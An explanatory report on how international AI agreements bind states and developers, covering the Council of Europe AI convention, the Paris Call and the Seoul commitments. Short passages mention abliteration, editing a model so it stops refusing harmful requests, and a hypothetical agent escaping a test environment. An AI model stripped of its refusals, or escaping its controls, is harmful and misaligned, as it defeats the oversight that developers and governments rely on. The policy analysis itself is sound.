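# International agreements on frontier AI between parties with different legal duties and enforcement powers

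## Who can owe what to whom

International agreements on frontier AI are promises that governments, and sometimes AI companies, make to one another about how they will build, test, sell and supervise the most capable AI systems. The parties are subject to very different laws. One company may face a fine for conduct that its competitor abroad has only promised to avoid, and a government can sign a text without ever taking the further step that would bind it. Here, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, though each law defines the threshold differently. A developer is the company or laboratory that trains such a model.

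OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, could train a model in the United States, sell it to customers in the European Union and run it on computers in Abu Dhabi. The company, many of its customers and the machines would then be in three different jurisdictions. Abu Dhabi is a plausible location. According to Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), a rather promotional piece, OpenAI is a partner in Stargate UAE, a data-centre campus that a subsidiary of the Emirati technology group G42 is building, with a first phase due in the third quarter of 2026. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) describes a five-gigawatt site of 19.2 square kilometres.

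Suppose the United States, the EU and the United Arab Emirates conclude a treaty under which every frontier model must pass safety tests before release. The treaty binds only those three. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. International organisations such as the EU can also conclude treaties. A company cannot become a party to such a treaty, so OpenAI would owe nothing under it directly. OpenAI would have a duty once one of the parties turned the treaty duty into domestic law, usually by passing a statute, though courts in some countries apply certain treaty terms directly. If Congress never passed the statute, OpenAI would have broken no obligation, but the United States would be in breach, because Article 27 of the convention bars a party from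 using its own internal law as an excuse.

A statute binds a company directly, but only within the legislature's jurisdiction. The EU's AI Act can impose duties on OpenAI because OpenAI sells in Europe. A European regulator can demand documents from the company and fine it, but cannot send inspectors into a building in Abu Dhabi without the UAE's permission. Congress is better placed because it can give an American company orders about servers abroad.

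Contracts bind whoever signs them. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI, G42 and the Emirati state oil company ADNOC announced a multi-year partnership to use AI models in planning oil production (UA.News, *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Although the Emirati state owns ADNOC, the deal is not a treaty, because OpenAI is not a state. A contract of this kind could in principle give the customer stronger rights than any regulator has, such as a right to inspect the model's logs, but it gives no rights to neighbouring countries.

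The last type is the political commitment, a public promise by states, companies or both that they do not intend to be legally binding. OpenAI has also made one of these, by signing the Paris Call of 9 November 2026 with six heads of state or government. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) took its list of these leaders from the Canadian prime minister's office, and the list includes no American or Emirati leader.

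If someone used the model, running in Abu Dhabi, to break into hospital computers in Ghana, Ghana would have no legal claim under any of the four instruments, even though together they cover much of what OpenAI does. Ghana is not a party to the testing treaty or the contract, and enforcing the AI Act is up to European authorities. Ghana could publicly press OpenAI to honor the pledge, and that may work, but no court will enforce it. Outside these instruments, Ghana could prosecute the attacker if it could catch him. It might also have a claim under general international law against a state that took no reasonable care to stop the harm, but that claim would be harder to win.

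| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can check | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States and international organisations that have consented to it, once it is in force for them | The other parties; an inspection body only if the treaty sets one up | The other parties, within the limits of international law; a court or tribunal only if the parties have accepted it |
| Domestic or EU statute | Companies and people within the legislature's reach | Regulators and courts, with the powers the statute gives them | Regulators and courts, by fines and orders |
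| Contract | The sides that signed it | The sides, as far as the contract gives them access | A court or arbitrator, when one side brings a claim |
| Political commitment | Nobody in law | Anyone, but only from what the signatories choose to disclose | Nobody in law; others can criticise or stop cooperating |

### Checking and punishing

The two right-hand columns need separate terms. Verification is gathering evidence of whether a member keeps its commitments. Enforcement is penalizing a member, a developer or an outsider (a state or developer that has not joined the agreement) for breaking or refusing a rule. People often conflate the two, which is a mistake in AI because one party can easily have the power to verify and another the power to enforce. In the Abu Dhabi case, the Emirates control access to the machines, while the EU can impose fines.

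*Treaty-Following AI*, a law article about AI agents that would refuse to breach a designated treaty, describes the obstacles to agreements between states on advanced AI. The first is monitoring. To show that it keeps the treaty, a state has to let others watch how it instructs and uses its AI systems, which may expose secrets unrelated to the treaty. Another is the difficulty of trusting promises about the future. A leading state might promise to share the future benefits of AI, in part to avert an arms race. The other side then needs some assurance that the leader will keep its promise years later, when it may be far stronger than it was at the signing. Better inspection would make monitoring easier but would do very little to provide that assurance.

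K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a short review from a British development-research programme, makes the case for non-binding agreements. They have no built-in penalty for non-compliance, so more participants join. They are also quicker to adopt, easier to change, and open to companies and civil society as well as governments. The review's main example is UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, for which it counts 193 signatories. That number shows broad participation but not whether any signatory changed what it does, and the review itself calls the recommendation only "theoretically" effective. Still, a binding treaty would not bind the countries that matter most for frontier AI if the countries where developers are based refused to join, and the negotiators of AI texts have had that in mind.

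### From signature to duty

The word "signed" causes the most confusion in news reports about treaties, because signature has different effects in different treaties. A treaty may provide that signature alone expresses consent to be bound. More often, for significant agreements, a state signs first and consents later by ratification, the formal act by which it establishes, towards the other states, that it accepts the treaty as binding. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty of this second type. Many constitutions require a vote in parliament before ratification, but that vote is a domestic step and not ratification in this sense. A state normally ratifies by exchanging documents with the other states or by depositing one with whoever keeps the treaty's records.

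Even a state that has ratified a treaty may not yet have to perform it, because a treaty enters into force on its own terms, commonly after a set number of ratifications. If the testing treaty needs five, the third state to ratify has given its consent but does not yet owe tests to anyone. It becomes a party, meaning a state that has consented and for which the treaty is in force, once the fifth state has ratified and any waiting period has ended. From then on, it must perform the treaty in good faith.

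Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The duty's effect on AI is uncertain. Letting one developer release one untested model would probably not defeat the purpose of a testing treaty, since the state could start testing the day after it ratified. Helping a developer publish the full files of a dangerous model the week before the treaty entered into force might, because the release could not be reversed. The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 and has never ratified it, but it accepts much of the content as customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and regard as obligatory.

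### Telling a pledge from a treaty

The table lists a treaty in one row and a political commitment in another, and one can usually tell which is which. Hollis (2020), in *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements*, a report for the Organization of American States, sorts agreements by the law behind them: international law governs treaties, domestic law generally governs contracts, and a political commitment's force does not come from law. But all three can look alike on paper. Hollis warns that there are "no magic words", and that states may use different tests for whether they have made a treaty. Even "shall", the usual verb for a legal duty, is much weaker in a phrase like "shall work towards".

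Whether a text is legally binding depends on what the participants intended. The Institut de Droit International (1983), an association of international lawyers, took that view for texts of uncertain character, and the International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law, is now working out the details. In June 2026, *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presented the first five draft conclusions of the Commission's drafting committee. They define a non-binding agreement as a written one that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. The words "as such" allow for indirect legal effects. For instance, a non-binding text can help a court interpret a treaty, and it can have binding effects under a participant's domestic law.

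The committee disagreed most over disclaimers. Many texts include a sentence stating that they are not legally binding, and some members wanted that sentence to create a presumption to that effect. Others objected that governments could then write a text full of legal duties and cancel them with one sentence. As a compromise, the committee treated the disclaimer as "normally sufficient" to show that the parties did not intend to be bound. It may not be enough if the rest of the text contradicts it, for example by sending disputes to binding settlement. A modest title does not prove that a text is non-binding either. In 2017 the International Court of Justice treated a memorandum of understanding between Kenya and Somalia as a treaty.

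The draft is provisional, and the commission will not take up the list of signs that parties intend to be bound until its next session. A more serious limit for AI is that the draft covers only agreements among states and international organisations. The committee deliberately left out a phrase that might have included private entities. The most careful legal work under way on non-binding agreements therefore does not deal with what a company owes when it signs alongside governments, as companies very often do with AI pledges. For now, the answer has to come from each country's domestic law.

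### Where the developers are

All this matters more because frontier developers are concentrated in a few countries, so most governments have none at home to regulate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. Companies produced over 90 per cent of the year's notable models, led by OpenAI with 19, Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. "Notable" is a wider category than "frontier" and includes models that are highly cited or of historical interest. The underlying dataset is hand-picked, and a model with authors in two countries can count for both.

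The imbalance is greater by a stricter measure, an index of general capability from Epoch AI, the research group whose dataset Stanford used. By that index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025. Epoch lists Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom, so the United Kingdom has some claim to a frontier developer of its own, though the parent company is American.

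A government has direct power over a developer when it controls something the developer needs: its headquarters and staff, its computers, or access to a market it depends on. The United States controls the headquarters and staff of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and China controls those of Alibaba and DeepSeek. The EU controls access to its market. The Emirates are acquiring computers, though on a small scale next to the United States. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Most states have little or none of these sources of power. Ghana can pass an AI statute, but a developer that dislikes it can stop selling there, and an attacker in another country can still use the model against a Ghanaian hospital.

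Even the home government has little control over some models after their release. Several of the leading Chinese models in Epoch's table, and a few American ones, have open weights, which means that anyone may download and run them. Beijing can regulate Alibaba's next release, but it can do little about copies of the last one that are already on servers abroad.

Power over AI companies is only one sort of power. Taiwan had no model in Stanford's chart, yet one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. States with a chokepoint like that can bargain, but few have one. The rest want an agreement because they lack power over the companies and depend on persuading Washington, Beijing or Brussels to use theirs. This difference in power also means that identical duties for every party would be odd. Ghana, for example, has no frontier laboratories, so a promise to inspect them would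 require nothing of it.

The first question is how duties under one agreement come to differ, whether by design or because some members accept less than others. The second is whether anything can hold states and developers outside the agreement to its rules. Even if an agreement has the right members, someone still has to check compliance and penalize breaches, when perhaps only one member has access to the laboratories.

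## How one treaty binds its parties differently

Each party to the Council of Europe's convention on AI decides how far to apply it to companies. The Council is an organisation of 46 European states, separate from the EU. It opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the negotiations.

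The convention defines AI systems broadly enough to cover both a frontier model and a tax office's fraud detector, and it has no compute threshold (an amount of training computation above which a rule applies). Parties promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If a model helped someone make a pathogen for an attack, the convention would be relevant only because the attack threatened people's rights, presumably the right to life.

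Parties to the AI convention have different duties because of what each one declares and exempts and, in federal states, because of how the constitution divides power. The convention does not set different duties for different classes of state, unlike treaties such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has separate duties for states with and without nuclear weapons.

### Public bodies and companies

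Article 3 requires every party to apply the convention to what its public authorities do with AI and to what companies do with it on those authorities' behalf. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), a commentary published with the text, counts work under public contracts as work on the state's behalf. If a health ministry hired OpenAI to decide which patients doctors should see first, the party would have to apply the convention to that work.

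The treaty's substantive duties are in Chapters II to VI, which require measures to protect courts and elections, make AI systems transparent and hold someone accountable for harm. According to the Council of Europe's summary of the rules on remedies, people must get enough information to challenge a decision that an AI system made or largely shaped, and must be able to complain to an authority. Parties must also provide for risk assessments and, where appropriate, for testing systems before their first use.

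Parties have a looser duty regarding companies that act on their own account. Each party must "address risks and impacts" from these companies' activities in a manner that fits the convention's object and purpose. It can do so by applying Chapters II to VI to the companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. The Council of Europe's commentary says the other measures may be voluntary and need not include a new statute, so a government could rely on a code of conduct that developers choose to sign. The duty to address the risks is still binding, according to the commentary. It also says governments that choose this route are expected to develop their approach over time, but the treaty does not oblige them to.

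Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, records three declarations as of late October 2026. Norway declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures without naming any. The EU will apply the chapters through its AI Act to companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the Union. The other signatories had made no declaration by then and can wait until they ratify to make one.

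The difference between Norway's choice and Ukraine's may be smaller than it looks. Even the chapters mostly require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing law can be enough, and the commentary accepts guidance and other non-binding measures here too. Norway has, however, accepted a fixed list of subjects. For example, it will need some measure on remedies for people harmed by companies' AI systems, while Ukraine could argue that its own approach deals with the risks in another way.

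### What the convention leaves out

A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whether an intelligence agency or a private laboratory carries them out. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human-rights law. The convention does cover any civilian uses of the same model, but it creates no outside body to check a government's claim that a project serves national security. National defence is outside the convention altogether, because the Council of Europe's statute excludes it.

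The exemption for research probably matters most for frontier developers. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would normally not cover a training run on closed machines, but it would cover a trial in which an unreleased AI agent handled real patients' records, because a mistake could violate their privacy. The text does not settle whether a model counts as available for use when a developer's own staff use it for months before its release, though one could argue that it does.

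Once the developer releases the model, the convention covers it again, in principle including how it was designed and built. That could help with a biased hiring tool, which its maker can correct, but it helps less if the danger lay in the research itself. The research exemption does not remove the parties' duty to exchange information, "as appropriate", about significant risks that arise in research.

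### Options and reservations

A party can also reduce its duties under many treaties by making a reservation. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a reservation as any statement, whatever it is called, that a state makes when signing or joining a treaty to exclude or change the legal effect of certain provisions for itself. States may generally make reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they conflict with the treaty's object and purpose. Article 34 of the AI convention allows only one reservation, which is for federal states.

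A federal state that makes this reservation must still apply the convention to its central government. Where a matter falls to its constituent states and the constitution does not oblige them to legislate, the central government need only send them the relevant provisions with a favourable opinion and encourage them to act. According to the Council of Europe's commentary, the clause is meant to let as many states as possible join, and any resulting gaps must come from the constitution or similarly basic rules about the division of powers. If the United States ratified with this reservation, it would probably have little effect on OpenAI, since Congress can regulate companies that sell across state lines. It could have a much larger effect on a state police force's use of face recognition. Overheid.nl lists no federal reservation so far.

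Ukraine's choice of other appropriate measures is not a reservation, although Overheid.nl's change log lists it as an "added reservation". Article 3 offers both options, and a party that picks either one accepts the treaty in full. Under the Vienna Convention, a state's consent to a treaty that offers a choice between provisions is effective only if the state makes clear which provision it accepts. If Ukraine's declaration were a reservation, Article 34 of the AI treaty would prohibit it.

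Reservations and declarations under Article 3 also differ in practice. Other parties can object to a reservation that the treaty does not expressly authorise, but not to Ukraine's choice of option, since the treaty offers it to everyone. They can still complain later that Ukraine's measures are inadequate. A state normally makes a reservation by the time it joins and can withdraw it later, whereas it can change an Article 3 declaration at any time and in either direction. Norway could become stricter or laxer without anyone's permission, so its present declaration is a weaker assurance to other parties than it seems.

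If a state excludes a provision through a reservation, the other parties can generally rely on the same exclusion in their dealings with it. A choice under Article 3 does not have this effect, so Norway's declared obligations apply toward every other party, including those that declared less.

### When a laboratory harms people in another country

Suppose the convention is in force for two states, A and B. Like Norway, A has declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to companies, including its laboratories. B has chosen other appropriate measures and relies on a voluntary safety code. A laboratory in B sells an AI agent to private hospitals in A, and the agent publishes 50,000 patients' records online.

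A can demand that B address the risk, but not that B apply Chapters II to VI to the laboratory, because B never accepted that duty for private companies. A might ask whether the code covered agents with access to medical records, whether the laboratory had signed it and whether anyone in B had checked. A would have a fair claim that B had breached the treaty if B had only a vague statement of good intentions, but a much weaker one if the code was sensible and the laboratory ignored it. The leak proves that something went wrong at the laboratory, but not that B failed to take appropriate measures.

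A also has to find somewhere to bring the claim. Article 29 requires the two states to negotiate or use another peaceful method of their choice, and both have to agree on the procedure. The convention gives A no right to take B to court. A could go to the International Court of Justice only if both states had accepted its jurisdiction in some other way. They could also take the dispute to the Conference of the Parties, a body of representatives from every party, which can help them reach a settlement but cannot impose one.

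Even without a dispute, the Conference can recommend how to interpret the convention. It could advise, for instance, that a voluntary code is an appropriate measure only if someone monitors it. The recommendation would not bind B, but according to the Council of Europe's commentary, parties should take such advice into account in good faith. A cannot call a meeting alone. The Council's Secretary General convenes the Conference when necessary, and must do so at the request of a majority of the parties or of the Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body.

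B must also report to the Conference within two years of becoming a party, and periodically after that, on what it has done about both public authorities and companies. A would therefore get a written account of B's code, though perhaps long after the leak. The convention provides no inspectors to check that account at the laboratory, and it does not empower the Conference to fine or suspend a party for breaking the treaty. The Conference can restrict a state's participation only after the state has lost its membership of the Council of Europe for a serious violation of the organisation's basic principles, or after a comparable break with a non-member.

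A body in B would be the most likely to obtain the laboratory's records. Article 26 requires each party to have at least one independent and impartial mechanism to oversee compliance, with the powers and expertise it needs. In B this might be the data protection authority. The commentary allows oversight inside a government department, provided it has enough distance from the people it supervises. A cannot give the authority orders, but it can ask B to have the authority investigate and can ask for information about the risk under the duty to cooperate.

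A also has its own duties to the patients. Because it applies the remedies chapter to companies, the patients must be able to complain to an authority in A. That authority could act against the hospitals, and against the laboratory if A's law applied to it. A fine would be harder to collect from a company with all its money in B.

With the roles reversed, B could hold A to more than A could hold B to. If a laboratory in A harmed patients in B, B could ask A to show that it had applied the convention's rules on risk management, accountability and remedies to the laboratory. B would still have no court to go to. If B had obtained its lighter duty through a permitted reservation, A might have claimed the same relief towards B. Even then, the relief would mean little in a human-rights treaty, because A would still have to protect the people it had promised to protect.

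### What EU law adds

Article 27 requires EU members to apply EU rules to one another on matters that the convention covers. Other parties must do the same so far as EU rules bind them, which could include Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein through their participation in the EU's internal market. These states must still respect the convention's object and purpose, and must apply it in full towards all other parties. A German laboratory that harmed patients in France would therefore be subject to the AI Act and other EU law, while a comparable case between Germany and Japan would fall under the convention if both were bound by it.

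EU law protects people inside the Union with enforcement powers that the convention lacks. Authorities can fine companies under the AI Act. If a member state fails to apply the Act, the European Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually order it to pay a financial penalty. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) reproduces the proposal for the EU to conclude the convention on behalf of the Union. Agreements that the EU concludes bind its member states under EU law, so this one would bind them even though none has signed it separately.

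The fines do not depend on the convention, because the AI Act came first and would bind companies in Europe without it. Once the convention is in force, the EU will also owe other parties a duty to deal with the risks from companies. If it repealed much of the AI Act, it would need other measures to meet that duty. A state outside the EU could raise the matter at the Conference but could not use the Commission's powers.

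The EU's declaration may also not cover some harm abroad, because it refers to companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the European Union. A laboratory in Paris that sold a model only to customers in Japan might not fit that description, although the EU would still have the general duty to address risks from private companies.

### Ratifications so far

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reported that only the EU had deposited its instrument by September 2026, but that report is now out of date.

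The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), the treaty office's monthly log, dates the EU's ratification to 15 May. The European Parliament had already consented to the EU concluding the treaty, the EU's equivalent of ratification, by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the vote as consent to the EU's signature, but the EU had signed in 2024.

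Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's log for that month. Its November log listed nothing further on the convention as of the 26th. That makes two of the five required ratifications, including one of the three that must come from member states. The EU's ratification does not count towards those three because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe.

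| Position | States and organisations |
|---|---|
| Ratified | EU; Bosnia and Herzegovina |
| Signed only, members of the Council of Europe | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| Signed only, from outside the Council of Europe | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay |
| Took part in the negotiations from outside, not signed | Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Holy See, Mexico, Peru |

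Albania signed most recently, in June, bringing the total to 21 signatures according to the Council of Europe (2026). Three more signatories, at least two of them Council members, must ratify before the convention can enter into force. If all three ratified in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027, the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. Until then the convention has no parties in the strict sense, although the Council's summary page lists the EU as one.

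Bosnia's ratification brings that date closer but does not bring any leading laboratory under the treaty. The United States has signed but not ratified. China took no part in the negotiations, so it can join only by invitation. The Committee of Ministers can issue one once the convention is in force, but only if every existing party consents. The United Arab Emirates and Ghana would need the same invitation, so a single party could keep any of these three countries out.

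### The case against the convention and the case for it

Critics complain that the duties are vague and that nobody can punish a breach, and the text largely supports them. A government with decent human-rights laws could ratify, report on the laws it already had and change very little. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, has urged full coverage of the private sector, which Article 3 leaves to each party. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links the way the treaty covers public authorities and private actors to its negotiation within the Council of Europe. That helps to explain the result, since the drafters wanted a text for countries with quite different approaches to regulating companies.

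The convention's defenders can reply that a stricter text would have attracted fewer countries. Five of the eleven states that negotiated from outside the Council have signed, including the United States, which is a better result than a purely European treaty could have achieved. But none of the five has ratified, and the other six did not sign even with the lighter option available. Nobody can know how many would have signed a stricter version. The evidence so far suggests that flexibility may have helped win signatures, but does not yet show that it can lead a country outside Europe to accept the duties.

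Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer in Washington, calls the treaty "expressive hard law". He argues, according to Portfolio, that the convention is hard law in form because it is a treaty rather than a recommendation, but that for now it works mainly as a signal. Governments gain reputation by signing the first binding international treaty on AI, without having to overhaul their own law immediately. Signing still has legal effect, in his view, because signatories already have a duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

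The description is good, but it covers two separate weaknesses. The supervisory bodies have not started work because too few states have ratified the treaty, and three more ratifications would allow them to start. Bosnia's ratification helps with this delay, but it does not tighten the parties' loose duties, because the treaty is designed to give them a wide choice of measures and would still do so after entry into force.

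Portfolio's account offers two explanations for the delay, but gives no evidence from a particular government for either. One is ordinary domestic procedure, which can include consultation between ministries and new rules. The other is that governments may worry that the Conference of the Parties could gradually establish shared expectations about what the convention requires, while their competitors accept no similar commitments. If the second explanation is right, some governments expect the Conference's non-binding advice to limit them more than the critics expect it to.

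## Pledges signed by governments and companies together

The Council of Europe's convention binds governments and leaves each to deal with its own companies. Companies also sign joint pledges, which therefore address them directly but have no legal force of their own. The main recent example is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and AI companies signed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted at the Élysée Palace. About 50 people attended in person or by video.

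ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the French presidency considers the declaration the first to link AI companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. That overstates the declaration's novelty, since companies from several countries had made more detailed promises in Seoul in 2024. Governments and companies less often sign the same text, although France had used that format before, in the 2019 Christchurch Call against terrorist content online.

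The Paris Call assigns some promises to every signatory, some to "policy makers" and some to "developers of frontier models". These promises depend on one another. A developer can warn a government about a runaway agent only if someone in the government is available to receive the warning, and an employee who reports her own laboratory needs legal protection that only the government can give. But neither side can sue the other for breaking its promises.

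### Who signed in Paris

Official copies of the declaration list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies are on both lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list also includes a tenth company, Sakana AI of Tokyo, and four civil-society groups.

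Japan signed, according to the later official copy, and Global News also counts it among the endorsers. The Canadian page noted that the list was still being updated, so the three extra governments may have joined overnight. A Dutch official may instead have copied the attendance list, because the Dutch copy names France and exactly the eight countries whose leaders took part in ABC Color's account. An update also would not normally drop a company, but the Dutch copy omits Sakana AI. On the evening of 10 November, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, still counted six states and ten companies. Six governments and nine companies are therefore certain, and the other three governments are probable. Some reports give seven companies, which seems to be the number whose executives attended.

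The wording also differs. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian copy omits it. The word appears in the introduction, so the omission probably changes little. A treaty has a depositary that keeps the authentic text and the list of parties, which makes such discrepancies less likely, but nobody seems to have that role for the Paris Call.

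The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. Stanciuc and BetaKit both report that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. xAI, Nvidia, Alibaba and DeepSeek are on neither official list. The United Arab Emirates is also absent, although it joined other declarations that month. According to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026), it signed one in Paris on protecting children from untested models. A week later it joined the United States and eight other countries in the San Francisco Declaration, on protecting sensitive technology and the infrastructure behind AI. The Paris Call remains open to new signatories.

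### What each side promised

| Subject | Governments | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Help build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks | The same, and support tests by independent evaluators "where appropriate" |
| Disclosure | Publish evaluation findings that are not sensitive, in a standard format | The same, and disclose each model's capabilities, limits and known risks |
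| Shutdown | No separate promise | Install mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use |
| Warnings | Share information on serious incidents; give whistleblowers a confidential channel | Share information on serious incidents |
| Harm | Recognise the need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | No separate promise |

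The verbs in the declaration vary in strength. Developers "commit" to disclose risks and install shutdown mechanisms, but only "acknowledge" the danger that users will strip the safeguards from a model. One way to do this is abliteration, which means editing a model's internal numbers so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Governments likewise "commit" to whistleblower channels but only "recognize the need" for clear liability laws, so a government that does nothing about liability has not clearly broken its pledge.

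The developers' firmest promise is to be able to shut down their models. It covers training and internal use, which the Council of Europe's convention mostly leaves out. The text does not specify when developers must shut a model down, and the words "within their control" exclude copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded. The clauses on frontier developers apply mostly to OpenAI and Anthropic, and perhaps to Microsoft and Mistral, because the other signatories include companies such as Hugging Face, which mainly hosts other people's models, Synthesia, which makes video avatars, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators.

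The developers left themselves more discretion on independent testing. They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets an outside group test its models for a week, on terms the company wrote, could reasonably claim to have kept this promise without changing anything.

The declaration's section on warnings opens with a commitment to early-warning systems, but the signatories then only "recognize the value" of better reporting on serious cyber incidents and on incidents in which people lose control of an AI system. They also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. If an Anthropic agent escaped from a test environment, the company would find no deadline in the declaration for reporting it and no office to contact. The declaration also leaves the definition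 of a serious incident to later work.

All signatories also "commit to ensure strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. This promise could matter more than the rest, but its content depends on the country. Mistral already has to follow the AI Act, so the promise adds nothing for it at home. In a country whose authorities have neither set nor recognised a standard for frontier models, a developer has nothing to comply with. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, seems to have wanted states to have this flexibility. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), a rough translation, she stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

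The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. The French communiqué also did not include a timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews.

### What became of the Seoul commitments

The Paris Call cites the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 as part of its groundwork. Sixteen companies made these commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, and four more joined later. The two host governments announced the commitments, while states made their own promises in separate declarations. The Seoul commitments had a wider membership among developers than the Paris Call, including Google, Meta, xAI, Zhipu AI from China, and two Emirati organisations, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute.

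Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. In the extreme case, a company that could not keep the risks below its thresholds would not develop or deploy the model at all. Companies chose their own thresholds, so two companies could keep the same promise while accepting very different levels of risk. The commitment is still more exact than the Paris Call, which does not require any thresholds.

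*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests frontier models, lists twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, all of them Seoul signatories. On that count, ten months after the deadline, eight of the twenty signatories had not clearly published a safety policy, which was the main commitment. Some of the twelve were late. xAI, for example, published a draft for the February summit and the final version only in August.

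It is easier to count the companies that have published frameworks than to establish whether they follow them, as a dispute about Google shows. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the usual safety report, and published the information in stages over the following weeks. Time reported that August that sixty British parliamentarians had accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, while Google maintained that it was keeping them. The Seoul commitments include public transparency but do not require a report by the day of release, and they let companies withhold some sensitive commercial information. Both sides could therefore defend their reading, and the commitments do not provide for anyone to decide between them.

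Companies have also loosened their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of adjusting its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped its pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It is debatable whether this breaches the Seoul commitments, because they let each company write and revise its own framework. But the promise to stop was the most demanding commitment in the Seoul text, and other laboratories have little reason to rely on it if a company can revise it alone under competitive pressure.

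### Two attempts to score the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study of compliance. It examines eight older voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as testing before release, reporting on capabilities and protecting model weights from theft. The study scores each company against a detailed rubric based on the commitments, using what the company had publicly disclosed.

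OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still guard its weights well and keep its methods secret to avoid helping thieves. The study measures what outsiders can confirm, which is the right measure for judging whether a pledge allows accountability, but it may understate what companies do. It could also overstate it, if a company describes a practice that it neglects. The scores also can't show that the pledge caused any company's behavior, such as OpenAI's publication of its test results, because the study did not compare signatories with similar companies that had not signed.

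The closest equivalent for Seoul is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues at SaferAI, one of the civil-society groups that later endorsed the Paris Call. The paper assessed twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Almost none of the frameworks quantified the risk the company would tolerate or specified a capability at which it would pause.

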